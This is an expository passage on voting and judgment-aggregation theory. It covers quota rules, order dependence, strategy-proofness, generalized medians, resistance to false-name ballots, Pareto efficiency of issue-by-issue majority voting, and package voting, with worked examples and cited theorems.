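A group can have equal quotas and consistent answers if it is willing to leave some questions unanswered. Nine judges who require seven votes for either answer to each question will never contradict themselves. But any three of them can prevent an answer, and if they voted by tossing coins, they would leave 82% of questions open. According to List, such rules risk stalemate because small minorities can veto any judgment.

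The group may also fail to accept what follows from its own answers. Suppose five of the nine judges say yes to both the duty and the act, two say yes only to the duty, and two only to the act. The duty and the act each get seven votes, so the court accepts both. Liability gets only five, so the court reaches no decision on it, even though it follows from the other two findings. Dietrich and List show that when three or more answers can contradict one another, unanimity is the only quota that, if used for every question, ensures the group always accepts what follows from its other answers.

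The alternative is to take the questions in order and let earlier answers settle later ones. Such a *sequential* rule is always consistent but gives up independence, and the order can decide the outcome. For example, Dietrich and List's government might also have to vote on the principle that it should act if and only if the weapons exist.

| | Do the weapons exist? | Is the principle right? | Should the government act? |
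|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

If the government votes on the weapons and the principle first, it decides that there are no weapons and concludes that it should not act. If it votes on the action and the principle first, it decides to act and concludes that the weapons exist. If it votes on the principle last, it rejects the principle. In each case the government overrules the majority on the last question, so whoever sets the order can choose which majority is overruled.

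Some orders for deciding linked questions are easier to defend than others. A government that first decides on the facts and the principle has reasons for what it does, whereas one that infers that weapons exist from its wish to act is reasoning backwards. List notes that order dependence can be a virtue when some questions have priority, as constitutional questions do over ordinary legislation. This defence works only if people agree on the priority before they know how the votes will turn out.

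Raising the quota limits how much the order of the questions matters. Dietrich and List prove that if a quota rule is consistent, changing the order can never turn a yes into a no under its sequential version. But the order can still decide whether the group answers at all. If the nine judges vote on liability first, the 5–4 split leaves the question open. If they vote on it last, their findings on the duty and the act make the defendant liable. For the order never to matter, the quota rule must also accept everything that follows from its answers, which for equal quotas in a case like this again means unanimity.

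A group can give up independence without choosing an order by adopting the consistent set of answers that differs least from the voters' answers in total. For the three judges this produces a tie, because each judge's set differs from the other two judges' sets on four answers in total. The only other consistent set, no to every question, differs on five. The defendant is liable under one of the tied sets but not the other two, so the verdict depends on the tie-breaking rule.

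## Strategy-proofness: when no voter gains by misreporting

The consistency guarantees assume that voters report what they think. When the three judges derive liability from their votes on the duty and the act, they find the defendant liable, although judge 2 disagrees. If judge 2 cares mainly about the verdict, it is better for judge 2 to falsely deny the duty, because only judge 1 would then affirm it and the claim would fail.

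A threshold rule is strategy-proof if no voter ever gains by misreporting. Whether a rule meets this condition depends on how many results are possible and what preferences voters may have over them.

### Two options

Suppose a group votes yes or no on a single question, nobody abstains, and every voter prefers one result to the other. A rule is then strategy-proof exactly when it is monotonic.

1. Under a monotonic rule, a voter who wants the proposal to pass has only one possible misreport, which is to vote no. That can never turn a failure into a pass. The same holds, with yes and no exchanged, for a voter who wants it to fail.
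2. If a rule is not monotonic, some coalition wins but loses when a further voter joins it. Suppose that voter wants the proposal to pass and exactly the members of the coalition vote yes. An honest yes defeats the proposal, and a dishonest no passes it.

The odd-number rule shows the second case. If A, B, C and D all want a proposal to pass and all vote yes, it fails because four is even, but D can make it pass by voting no.

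Every winning family is therefore strategy-proof, including those with vetoes or unequal weights. According to *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, Larsson and Svensson proved the same for rules under which both results are possible. Among anonymous rules, the strategy-proof ones are exactly the quota rules. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) credits this result to Hervé Moulin. Quotas of 0 and n + 1 are also strategy-proof, because no voter can change the result. Groups of voters cannot gain by misreporting either, since the members of a group that wants a yes are already voting yes.

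Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible results and voters may have any preferences, only dictatorships are strategy-proof. Under other rules, a voter whose favourite cannot win may do better by backing a second choice against a third. A quota rule with three or more possible results can therefore be strategy-proof only if voters' preferences are restricted.

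### Choosing a set of items

One such limit applies when a group chooses any number of items from a list, for example when it decides which applicants to hire. A voter's preferences are *separable* if the voter sees each applicant as either good or bad, and adding a good one always improves the set of people hired, whoever else is in it. The voter's favourite set then contains exactly the good applicants. A voter who would hire either of two rivals, but not both, does not have separable preferences.

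Barberà and colleagues proved that if voters have separable preferences and every set of items is a possible result, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it decides each item separately, using that item's own family of winning coalitions.

One direction of the proof is short. A voter's report on Ann affects only whether Ann is hired, and under separability, who else is hired doesn't change whether the voter wants her. Each applicant is therefore a yes-or-no question of the kind already discussed, and the voter does best by answering each one honestly.

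For the other direction, the harder step is to show that a strategy-proof rule can use only each voter's favourite set, not the rest of the ranking. The remaining steps follow from considering voters who care about one applicant above all.

1. Suppose a voter might report either of two favourite sets, both of which include Ann, and Ann is hired after one report but not after the other. A voter whose honest report is the unsuccessful one, and who cares above all about hiring Ann, would gain by switching. If neither set includes Ann, the same argument applies to a voter who cares above all about keeping her out.
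2. The decision on Ann therefore depends only on which voters include her, and not on what they report about anyone else.
3. Adding Ann to a ballot can never cause her rejection, since otherwise a voter who cares above all about hiring her would leave her off. Her list of winning coalitions is closed under adding voters.

Anonymity then reduces each winning family to a quota. The quota lies between 1 and n, because every set of items must be possible. Quotas may differ between items unless the rule is also neutral between questions, in which case they are all equal. These conditions don't ensure efficiency, because voters can be better off with a different set even when nobody gains by lying.

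### Options on a line

An order among the options can also limit preferences. Suppose the committee of five must set a budget between 1 and 9 million euros. Preferences are *single-peaked*, as in Duggan's theorem, if each member has a favourite amount, the peak, and likes amounts on either side less the further they are from it.

The committee can treat the choice as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the budget should be at most 1 million, at most 2 million, and so on. A member says yes if their peak is no higher than the amount in the question. Each question has a quota, and the committee adopts the smallest amount whose question gets enough yes votes to meet its quota.

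The quotas must never rise as the amount rises. Suppose "at most 4" needed three votes and "at most 5" needed four. If three members had peaks of 4 or less and the other two had peaks above 5, the committee would decide that the budget should be at most 4 but not at most 5.

The table uses peaks of 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9.

| "At most x?" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
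| Members who say yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Quota under simple majority | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quota under a rule that protects 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a quota of 3 throughout, the result is 4, the median peak. With quotas of 4 below 5 and 2 from 5 upward, the result is 5, although no member has that peak. Under the second rule, 5 acts as a status quo that changes only if at least four of the five members want to move it in the same direction. The budget falls below 5 only if at least four have lower peaks, and it rises above 5 only if fewer than two have peaks of 5 or less, which means that at least four want more.

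Moulin described the same rules in 1980 as *generalized medians*. Each rule adds n − 1 fixed ballots to the n voters' peaks and selects the median of all 2n − 1 numbers. The median is at most x when at least n of these numbers are at most x, so the quota for "at most x" is n minus the number of fixed ballots at or below x. Simple majority in the committee corresponds to fixed ballots at 1, 1, 9 and 9, and the rule that protects 5 corresponds to fixed ballots at 1, 5, 5 and 9. Placing all four at 1 selects the lowest peak, and placing all four at 9 selects the highest.

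No member can gain by lying. Suppose the result is 5 and a member's peak is 3. That member already voted for "at most 4", which failed, so reporting a false peak cannot make it pass. The lower questions still fail too, because their quotas are at least as high and they have no more supporters. Lying can therefore only leave the result at 5 or raise it, further from the member's peak. By the same reasoning, a member whose peak is above 5 can only leave the result unchanged or lower it.

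Moulin also proved the converse, that for single-peaked preferences generalized medians are the only anonymous, strategy-proof rules that always adopt an option when it is everyone's favourite. Under a strategy-proof rule, the result cannot change when a voter's reported peak moves without crossing it. So if a profile's result is nobody's peak, moving every lower peak to the bottom of the scale and every higher one to the top leaves the result the same. The result therefore depends only on how many peaks were below it. That number is between 1 and n − 1, so there are at most n − 1 such results, and they are the fixed ballots.

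Gallo also describes a version with n + 1 fixed ballots, which drops the requirement to adopt a unanimous favourite. This version also allows quotas of 0 and n + 1. A quota of six for every amount below 3 and zero for every amount from 7 upwards would keep the committee's budget between 3 and 7 whatever the members wanted.

Which rules are strategy-proof depends on the shape of voters' preferences as well as the order of the options. People may want a library near their homes but a nuclear plant as far away as possible. Gallo reports that if everyone has preferences of the second kind, with a least favourite point and satisfaction that increases with distance from it, every strategy-proof rule has at most two possible results. If the rule is also anonymous, it uses a single quota to choose between two sites.

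### Ballots that name a range

Some voters like several neighbouring options equally, such as times for a group dinner. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (Lederer, 2025) extends the "at most x" quotas to ballots that name a range of options. For each option x, a voter counts as 1 if their whole range is at or below x, 0 if it is all above x, and a fixed weight between 0 and 1 otherwise. A *position-threshold rule* averages these numbers over the voters and selects the lowest option whose average reaches its threshold, a share of voters between 0 and 1. If every voter names a single option, the rule is a generalized median.

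Suppose five friends can eat at 6–7, 6–9, 7–8, 8–9 and only 9 o'clock, and the weight and the threshold are both one half. At 7 o'clock, the first friend counts as 1, the second and third as one half each and the others as 0, so the average is 40%. At 8 o'clock it is 60%, which is above the threshold, so they eat at 8. With a weight of 1, only the start of each range would matter and they would eat at 7, while with a weight of 0, only the end would matter and they would eat at 9.

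Setting both numbers to one half is equivalent to replacing each range with two ballots, one at each end, and taking the median (the lower of the two middle ballots). Lederer proves that this is the only position-threshold rule that both chooses an option whenever more than half the voters name only that option and chooses an option common to all the ranges whenever one exists.

Lederer's main condition, *robustness*, requires that if a voter removes the option at one end of their range, the result stays the same or moves from that option to the next one in the range. Robustness implies strategy-proofness when each voter's range contains their favourite options and nobody prefers an option further from their range to a nearer one on the same side. Lederer proves that position-threshold rules are the only ones that satisfy robustness, anonymity, a technical continuity condition, the requirement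 that an option be chosen if every ballot contains only that option, and *reinforcement*. Reinforcement means that if two separate groups would choose the same option, the combined group does too.

### When preferences are not separable

Suppose Ann and Bob work well together but badly apart. Member A would most like to hire both, then neither, then Bob alone, then Ann alone. These preferences are not separable, and A may gain by lying about them.

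How easily A can gain by misreporting depends on the quotas. Suppose Ann needs all five votes, Bob needs three, and A learns that C's ballot omits Ann. Ann then cannot be hired, so A can leave Bob off the ballot. This may prevent the committee from hiring Bob alone and cannot make things worse for A. If Ann needed only three votes, A would have to know of three ballots without her before leaving Bob off became safe.

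Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, measures a rule's resistance to lying by how many ballots a voter must know before a safe misreport is possible. A misreport is safe if it might help the voter and cannot hurt, whatever is on the ballots the voter has not seen. Yoshimura proves that, for a quota rule with n voters, this number is the smaller of an item's quota q and the n − q + 1 votes that block it, taking the lowest value across all items. In a committee of five, quotas of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. For an odd number of voters, simple majority on every item is the best quota rule by this measure. For any anonymous rule that uses only favourites, adopts a unanimous favourite and never drops a winner that gains a supporter, the measure is at most half the number of voters, rounded up.

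When preferences need not be single-peaked, Yoshimura's formula for generalized medians is one plus the number of fixed ballots at the bottom of the scale or at the top, whichever is smaller. Translated into quotas, it is the same formula. In the budget example, a voter must know three ballots under simple majority and two under the rule that protects 5.

Arribillaga and Massó instead compare rules by which preferences ever give a voter a reason to lie. By this measure, quotas of 1 and n do best, and all the quotas in between are equally bad. Yoshimura points out that this reverses the ranking by how many ballots a voter must know to lie safely. Extreme quotas give fewer voters an opportunity to lie, but those voters need to know very little to do so safely. The count of known ballots is the more useful measure for a committee whose members announce their views beforehand. It is less useful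 for a national election, where nobody knows half the ballots but a voter may accept a small risk based on a good poll.

A weaker test rules out only *obvious* misreports, those whose best possible result is better than the best result of honesty, or whose worst possible result is better than the worst result of honesty. Under a unanimity quota for Ann, voter A can rule out the result A likes least, Ann alone, by omitting her. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) gives a test for such cases. In the form Yoshimura states for quotas, it allows exactly the quotas from 2 to n − 1. Under these quotas, every set of applicants remains possible whatever A reports, so the best and worst cases never change.

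### Coalitions

Generalized medians prevent groups as well as individuals from gaining by misreporting. If a group's members have peaks on both sides of the result, any change in the result makes some of them worse off. If all their peaks are below the result, they have already said yes to the "at most" question just below it, so the argument for a single voter applies to them together.

Separable preferences do not stop two voters from gaining by misreporting together. Suppose hiring takes three votes, A and C support Ann, B and D support Bob, and E supports neither, so neither applicant is hired. If A cares much more about hiring Ann than about keeping Bob out, and B cares much more about hiring Bob than about keeping Ann out, they can agree to vote for both. Each applicant then gets three votes, and A and B both prefer the result. With two or more items, no quotas prevent such trades,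 because for each item there is some profile in which one partner's vote can give the other the result they want.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* studies joint lies that a coalition can recognise as profitable without knowing how anyone else will vote. Such a lie either rules out a result that every member likes less than all the results still possible, or makes possible a result that every member likes more than any they could get by voting honestly. With three or more options and unrestricted preferences, dictatorships are the only rules based solely on voters' favourites that no coalition can manipulate in this way.

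Smaller coalitions are easier to resist. If a coalition cannot settle any item on its own, every set of items remains possible whatever its members report, so they have no obvious way to gain by lying. Simple majority on every item therefore gives the most protection of any quota rule. In a committee of five, it protects against coalitions of one or two.

This is a weak standard, though. When an odd number of voters choose between two options, the odd-number rule fully meets it, because any voter outside a coalition can reverse the result, so no coalition smaller than the whole electorate can guarantee an outcome. Yet under that rule D can make a proposal pass by voting against it.

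### Voters who do not reason case by case

Strategy-proofness helps voters only if they can see that honesty is best. In a secret ballot with a quota of 3, a supporter who votes yes may still see the proposal fail, and one who votes no may still see it pass. To understand that a yes is never worse, the supporter has to compare the two votes separately for each way the others might vote. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2024) builds on a stricter standard that Shengwu Li proposed in 2017. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if the group can carry it out step by step so that, whenever a voter must act, the worst result that can follow honesty is at least as good for that voter as the best that can follow a lie.

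If members vote one at a time and in public, honesty is obviously best for everyone only if each member who votes has an answer that ends the vote. For example, if a supporter's no still leaves a chance of passing, honesty is obviously best only if a yes makes passing certain. With five members, any yes ends the vote under a quota of 1, and any no ends it under a quota of 5. Under a quota of 2, 3 or 4, the first member to vote cannot settle the result. Of the quotas from 1 to n, only 1 and n therefore meet the condition, which reverses the ranking by known ballots.

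Arribillaga and colleagues relax the standard by dividing voters into groups. Members of a group vote simultaneously and can reason about one another's votes case by case, perhaps because they have talked beforehand, but they consider only the best and worst that other groups might do. In their procedure, a group passes the proposal if its yes votes exceed a set number and rejects it if they fall below it. If the yes votes equal that number, the next group votes.

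Simple majority among five voters fits this procedure if A, B, C and D vote first and E votes only if they split 2–2. Suppose exactly one of B, C and D votes yes. If A also votes yes, E decides the result, and if A votes no, the proposal fails. So if A supports the proposal, A loses nothing by voting yes, even if A expects E to vote no. Any other quota q works the same way if E votes only when exactly q − 1 of the others vote yes. But with a quota of 3, A, B and C could not vote first and leave the rest to D and E, because the result would still be open after either one or two yes votes.

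For a single yes-or-no vote, the stricter standard excludes more than it needs to, because most people can see that voting no will not help a proposal pass. The standard matters more for procedures with many steps or options, where honest voting may be best for reasons that most voters would never work out.

### Extra ballots under false names

If one person can open several accounts in an online vote, a quota of 3 offers no protection, since a single supporter can cast three ballots. Requiring a majority of votes cast does not help either, because each side can keep adding ballots.

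Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study rules under which nobody gains by casting copies of their own ballot or by staying away. They show that if voters have no ties in their preferences, a copy never changes the result under such a rule. The voter must like the result without the copy at least as much as the result with it, or they would gain by casting the copy. Now suppose the extra ballot comes from a second voter with the same preferences. That voter must like the result with the ballot at least as much as the result without it, or they would gain by staying away. Since there are no ties, the two results must be the same.

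If copying a ballot never changes the result, a rule for a single yes-or-no question can depend only on whether the ballots are all yes, all no or mixed. If a unanimous group also always gets its way, the only remaining choice is whether the proposal passes when the ballots are mixed. If it passes, the quota is 1, and if it fails, the rule is unanimity among those who vote. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report a corresponding theorem by Fioravanti and Massó for several items and separable preferences. If every set of items must be a possible outcome, the rules that are strategy-proof and immune to copied ballots are those that give each item a quota of 1 or require unanimity for it.

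Other rules can withstand copies if they need not be strategy-proof. One selects an item if more than half of the *different* ballots include it, however many people cast each one. Suppose A and B vote only for Ann and C votes for nobody. Only one of the two different ballots includes Ann, so she is not hired. If A also votes for Bob, two of the three different ballots include Ann and only one includes Bob, so the group hires just Ann, as A wanted. An impostor could do the same by casting several ballots that all name Ann but differ in who else they name.

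Which quotas survive also depends on the assumption that preferences are separable. With a quota of 1, a voter who would hire either of two candidates but not both has a reason to stay away once another voter has named one of them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that when voters may have any preferences over sets of items, no rule is immune to both copying and staying away if it uses only voters' favourite sets, treats items alike and can produce every set.

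## Pareto efficiency and its limits for threshold rules

When a group decides each question separately by a quota and voters have separable preferences, no voter gains by misreporting. The rule can still be inefficient, because every voter may prefer a different set of decisions to the one honest votes produce.

### Unanimous ballots and unanimous preferences

The weakest Pareto requirement concerns the ballots on one question. A proposal must pass if all n voters say yes and fail if all say no. The quotas from 1 to n meet this requirement, but 0 and n + 1 do not. (For group rankings, the weak and basic Pareto conditions make similar demands on each pair of options.)

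Efficiency is a stronger requirement because it concerns all the decisions together. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, define a requirement between the two. A rule is *weakly efficient* if it is never certain from the ballots alone that every voter would welcome a change. This is certain for a voter only if the voter disagrees with every answer that the change would reverse. If all voters disagreed with those answers, no quota from 1 to n would have produced them. All these quotas are therefore weakly efficient when the questions are separate.

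Nehring and Puppe interpret weak efficiency as protection against renegotiation. If every voter could veto any change after the vote, nobody could use the ballots alone to find a change that all voters were sure to accept. But voters know more about their preferences than their ballots reveal, so they may still find one.

### Three projects with one supporter each

Three people own the flats in a building and hold separate votes on a bike shed, a roof garden and a new intercom. Each owner wants a different project. A project is worth 3 to its supporter and −1 to each of the other two owners, who have to help pay for it.

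Each project gets one vote out of three, so simple majority rejects them all and every owner ends up with 0. If all three had passed, every owner would have 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. All three owners therefore prefer passing every project to passing none, although two of them oppose each project.

A quota of 1 would pass all three projects. If each project were worth only 1 to its supporter, the ballots would be the same, so all three would still pass, and every owner would end up with 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

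| Value of a project to its supporter | Each owner's total if none passes | Each owner's total if all pass | Quota of 1 | Quota of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | passes all, efficient | rejects all, inefficient |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | passes all, inefficient | rejects all, efficient |

*Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) uses the same pattern of votes to show that honest voting can be best for each voter and still lead to an inefficient result. The owners could agree to vote for every project. Nobody would gain by breaking that agreement alone, because the other two votes would still pass each project. But two owners can do better by voting for each other's projects and against the third owner's. Each of them then gets 3 − 1 = 2, and the third owner gets −2.

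### Why only a first choice is safe

Yes-or-no ballots do not record how much voters care about each question, so a rule guarantees Pareto efficiency only if its result is efficient for all separable preferences that fit the ballots. In *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) prove that a rule does this exactly when its result always matches at least one voter's entire ballot.

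1. If the result matches a voter's ballot, it is that voter's first choice, so that voter opposes any change.
2. If the result matches nobody's ballot, every voter disagrees with at least one of its answers. Suppose each voter cares more about one such answer than about all the other questions together. Then everyone would prefer to reverse every answer.

In the building, passing only one project would be efficient whatever the projects were worth, because it would be one owner's first choice. If every project has the same quota, the ballots can only lead to all three projects or none.

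### Counting dissenters

A dissenter on a question is a voter who disagrees with the group's answer to it. With n voters and a quota of q, a proposal can pass with up to n − q dissenters and fail with up to q − 1. The group's answers match nobody's ballot when every voter dissents on at least one question. As in Dietrich and List's proof about contradictory answers, this can happen exactly when the maximum numbers of dissenters on each question add up to at least n.

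- *One question.* Both n − q and q − 1 are smaller than n for every quota from 1 to n, so all these quotas are efficient.
- *Two questions, with quotas q and r.* Both proposals can pass, so (n − q) + (n − r) must be less than n, which means that q + r is at least n + 1. Both can fail, so (q − 1) + (r − 1) must be less than n, which means that q + r is at most n + 1. If the first passes and the second fails, (n − q) + (r − 1) must be less than n, so r is at most q. The opposite case makes q at most r. Both quotas are therefore (n + 1)/2, which is simple majority with an odd number of voters.
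- *Three or more questions.* On each question, the two limits n − q and q − 1 add up to n − 1. The larger one is therefore at least n/2, rounded down. For two or more voters, three times that number is at least n, so no quotas guarantee efficiency.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver prove the same limits for anonymous rules that treat all proposals alike, and leave open whether using different rules for different proposals could do better. The count shows that using different quotas for different proposals cannot. Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to repair its roof and four to plant a garden. A, B and C want both, and D and E want neither, so only the roof repair passes. If A, B and C care more about the garden, and D and E object more to the roof repair, all five would prefer the garden alone to the roof repair alone.

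Leaving some questions undecided does not guarantee Pareto efficiency either. Suppose five people vote and each answer needs four votes. A, B and C want two proposals that D and E oppose, so both questions stay open. If A, B and C care more about the first proposal and D and E care more about stopping the second, everyone would prefer passing the first and rejecting the second to leaving both open.

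### Giving up anonymity

If votes need not count equally, the same reasoning applies to winning coalitions.

1. Suppose a coalition can pass the first proposal but not the second. If its members vote yes to both and everyone else votes no to both, only the first passes, and nobody voted for that result. Both questions must therefore have the same winning family.
2. If two winning coalitions had no member in common, one could pass the first proposal and the other the second, although nobody supported both. If neither a coalition nor the voters outside it could win, each side could support a different proposal, and both would fail although nobody opposed both. Exactly one of the two sides must therefore win, which makes the family yes-no neutral.
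3. With three questions, any three winning coalitions must share a voter too. Only a dictatorship is yes-no neutral and has this three-way overlap.

With two questions, by contrast, any yes-no neutral family guarantees efficiency if the group uses it for both. For example, no quota is efficient for six voters, but a committee of six can guarantee efficiency by giving its chair a casting vote on both questions.

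Benoît and Kornhauser prove a more general result about elections that fill several seats separately in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (2009; later version published as *Only a dictatorship is efficient*, 2010). If preferences are separable and every seat has at least two candidates, only a dictatorship is efficient when there are three or more seats, or two seats with at least three candidates for one of them. The theorem allows a different rule for each seat and does not assume that the rules are anonymous, monotonic or strategy-proof.

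In one example, voters fill two seats by plurality, with three candidates for each seat. The voters form four roughly equal groups. Two groups elect their shared favourite to the first seat because the other two, who like that candidate least, split their votes. Those other two groups then elect their own favourite to the second seat in the same way. Every voter ends up with one favourite and one least favourite candidate, a pair they rank seventh of the nine possible pairs. All the voters would prefer the pair of compromise candidates.

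Separate votes can do even worse when preferences are not separable. Benoît and Kornhauser give an example in which the winning pair is every voter's last choice.

### Linked questions and dimension

The count of dissenters assumes that every combination of answers is possible. That is not true of the "at most x?" questions that set the committee's budget, since no budget is both at most 4 million and more than 5 million. With single-peaked preferences, every generalized median that adopts a unanimous favourite is efficient, however many such questions there are. The result is never below the lowest peak or above the highest, so the member with the highest peak opposes any cut and the member with the lowest opposes any increase, even if the result is nobody's first choice.

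Nehring and Puppe explain the difference using *dimension*, the size of the largest set of questions in which every two are independent. Two questions are independent if all four combinations of answers are possible. A single budget has dimension 1, separate budgets for parks and roads have dimension 2, and the building's three projects have dimension 3.

Their theorem covers preferences that are single-peaked in a broad sense: a voter prefers one result to another if it lies between the voter's favourite and that other result. A strategy-proof rule is then efficient if and only if it is weakly neutral and meets at least one of two further conditions:

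- The dimension is at most 2, and no minimal contradictory set of answers has more than two members.
- One voter is an *almost-dictator*. Such a voter decides between at least one pair of results alone. In addition, whenever everyone's favourite is one of two given results, this voter can block at least one of them.

Weak neutrality is stricter here than in Savaglio and Vannucci's definition, because any two independent questions must have the same winning family, whichever answer counts as yes. If the roof and garden questions are independent, they remain independent when the yes answer changes from "repair the roof" to "leave the roof alone". Yes and no must therefore have the same winning family, so an anonymous rule must be simple majority among an odd number of voters.

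For parks and roads, Nehring and Puppe conclude that the only anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rule takes the median parks budget and the median roads budget. Suppose someone proposes to spend less on parks and more on roads. A majority wants at least the median amount for parks, and a majority wants at most the median amount for roads. The two majorities share a voter, who opposes the proposal. The same argument applies to every other change.

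The court deciding on a duty, an act and liability does not meet the theorem's conditions, because "duty", "did it" and "not liable" form a minimal contradictory set of three answers. Its only complete and consistent quota rule requires unanimity for every yes, and that rule is inefficient. If some judges affirm only the duty and the others affirm only the act, the rule answers no to all three questions. But each judge may prefer three yeses, if the question they answered yes matters more to them than the other two.

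Nehring and Puppe also measure how far simple majority falls short of Pareto efficiency when there are three or more independent questions. If the number of voters is odd, at least one voter agrees with the majority on both of any two questions, so any improvement that everyone accepts must change at least three answers. This makes such improvements harder to find, but a negotiator who knows what each voter cares about most can still propose one, as in the building example.

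### Choosing an interval

Some groups must choose a range, such as the hours of a meeting or the span of a forecast. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, studies voters who each have a favourite interval and prefer others more the closer both ends are to those of the favourite. Yu proves that an efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof rule exists only for an odd number of voters. The rule takes the median starting point and the median end point.

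Counting dissenters again proves that this rule is efficient. Fewer than half the voters want a start later than the median start, and fewer than half want an end later than the median end, so at least one voter wants neither and opposes moving both times later. Similar counts rule out the other possible changes.

Problems can arise when the number of voters is even. For example, two of four colleagues want a workshop from 9:00 to 17:00, and the other two want one from 12:00 to 13:00. The two middle start times are 9:00 and 12:00, and the two middle end times are 13:00 and 17:00.

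- If the rule takes the earlier value both times, the workshop runs from 9:00 to 13:00. Everyone may prefer 12:00 to 17:00, if the first pair cares more about the end and the second pair more about the start.
- If it takes the later value both times, the workshop runs from 12:00 to 17:00. With the opposite priorities, everyone may prefer 9:00 to 13:00.
- If it takes the earlier start and the later end, it fails when two colleagues want 9:00 to 10:00 and two want 16:00 to 17:00. The result is a workshop from 9:00 to 17:00, and all four may prefer an hour at noon.
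- If it takes the later start and the earlier end, the same colleagues get a workshop that starts at 16:00 and ends at 10:00, which is impossible.

The interval problem has dimension 2, so the result fits Nehring and Puppe's theorem. Yu credits Block (2010) with using that theorem to show that the median is efficient when there are finitely many possible end points. Yu proves that on a continuous scale the median is the only rule that meets the conditions. But Yu also proves that with two or more voters, no anonymous and efficient rule, including the median, stops them from misreporting together.

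### How often majority voting is inefficient

A defender of separate votes can reply that inefficient results are rare. Nehring and Puppe calculate the chance for three voters who decide three independent questions by simple majority. If all rankings that fit their definition of single-peakedness are equally likely, the result is inefficient once in 18,432 cases. For that to happen, the result must match nobody's ballot, which occurs in 3 of 32 cases, and each voter must prefer the opposite result, as only 4 of the 48 possible rankings with a given first choice do.

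The chance of an inefficient result depends heavily on how preferences are modelled. If each voter instead gives every question a random weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weights, any given question outweighs the other two together in one case out of six, and the chance rises to 1 in 2,304. It may be much higher in real groups, because members often propose projects that benefit mainly themselves, as the flat owners did.

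In a large electorate with few questions, almost every combination of answers is somebody's first choice. Benoît and Kornhauser point out that even an absurd voting system would then be efficient. Efficiency therefore does little to recommend an outcome. If 900,000 voters are divided equally among the three owners' positions and one more voter wants no projects, simple majority rejects all three projects. Even if the other 900,000 would rather have all three, this outcome is efficient, but only because the last voter prefers it.

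When a ballot has many questions, there are too many combinations of answers for each to have a supporter. In 1990 Los Angeles County voted on 28 propositions, which allow more than 268 million combinations, about 150 for each of its 1.8 million voters. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, found that no voter had been on the winning side of every proposition. The ballots therefore do not guarantee that someone would object to switching to another combination, although a switch that everyone prefers is far less likely to exist among so many voters.

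### Voting on packages

The group could vote on whole packages of decisions. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve any number of combinations or rank them. Benoît and Kornhauser describe a simpler rule that uses ordinary ballots and adopts the combination with the most votes. The result is always efficient because it is somebody's first choice. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* reports that two ways of counting combinations would each have changed the outcome in Los Angeles County on three environmental propositions from the 1990 ballot.

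The main drawbacks of package voting are that it is complex, since 17 proposals make 131,072 packages, and that voters may gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, if the most common ballot wins, a voter whose favorite package is unusual does better to vote for the more acceptable of the two leading packages. Barberà and colleagues' theorem implies that if every package is possible and preferences are separable, any strategy-proof rule must decide each question separately.

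Putting a single package to a yes-or-no vote avoids both problems but gives power to whoever assembles it. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) examines this danger, assuming that voters care equally about every issue. Suppose A wants projects 1 and 2, B wants 1 and 3, C wants 2 and 3, and D and E want none. Only two of the five voters support each project, but a package of all three passes by three votes to two.

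### Taking account of how much voters care

Majority voting on each question is efficient if all voters share the same weights, even if those weights differ between questions. It leaves as few voters as possible disappointed on each question, so it minimises the total weighted disappointment. Any change that everyone preferred would reduce that total, so no such change exists. Cuhadaroglu and Laine (2012) characterise, under a mild condition, the largest class of separable preferences for which majority voting on each question is always efficient.

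Even when voters agree on how much each issue matters, most of them may dislike the overall result. Suppose A, B and C each want a different one of three projects, and D and E want all three. Every project passes by three votes to two. If the projects matter equally, A, B and C would each rather have none of them than all three, so a majority prefers the opposite of the outcome. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) studies this problem, known as Anscombe's paradox, when issues differ in importance.

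If the weights differ between voters, as in the building, the group can ask voters to report them. Suppose each flat owner divides 15 points among the three questions in proportion to how much each one matters to them. When a project is worth 3 to its supporter, each owner puts 9 points on their own project and 3 against each of the others, so every project passes 9 to 6. When it is worth 1, each owner puts 5 points on their own project and 5 against each of the others, so every project fails 5 to 10. Both results are efficient.

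But the owners now have a reason to exaggerate. In the second case, an owner who puts all 15 points on their own project gets it passed by 15 to 10. The other two projects tie at 5 to 5. If ties fail, that owner ends up with 1 instead of 0, while each of the other owners gets −1.

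## Thresholds for aggregating whole rankings

Ranking several options involves linked decisions, and voting on each pair separately by simple majority can produce a cycle. Savaglio and Vannucci study rules that put sets of options to the vote instead. Simple majority on these sets always yields a ranking, however many options there are, but it may tie two options even when every voter prefers the same one of the two.

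### Voting on blocks of options

Call a set of options a *block* if it contains at least one option but not all of them. A voter supports a block if they prefer everything in it to everything outside it. A voter who ranks a above b above c (abc for short) supports only {a} and {a, b}. A voter who ranks a first and ties b with c supports only {a}. The group finds its ranking in three steps.

1. Count the supporters of each block.
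2. Accept every block whose supporters reach its quota.
3. Rank x above y if some accepted block contains x but not y. If no accepted block separates them, they are tied.

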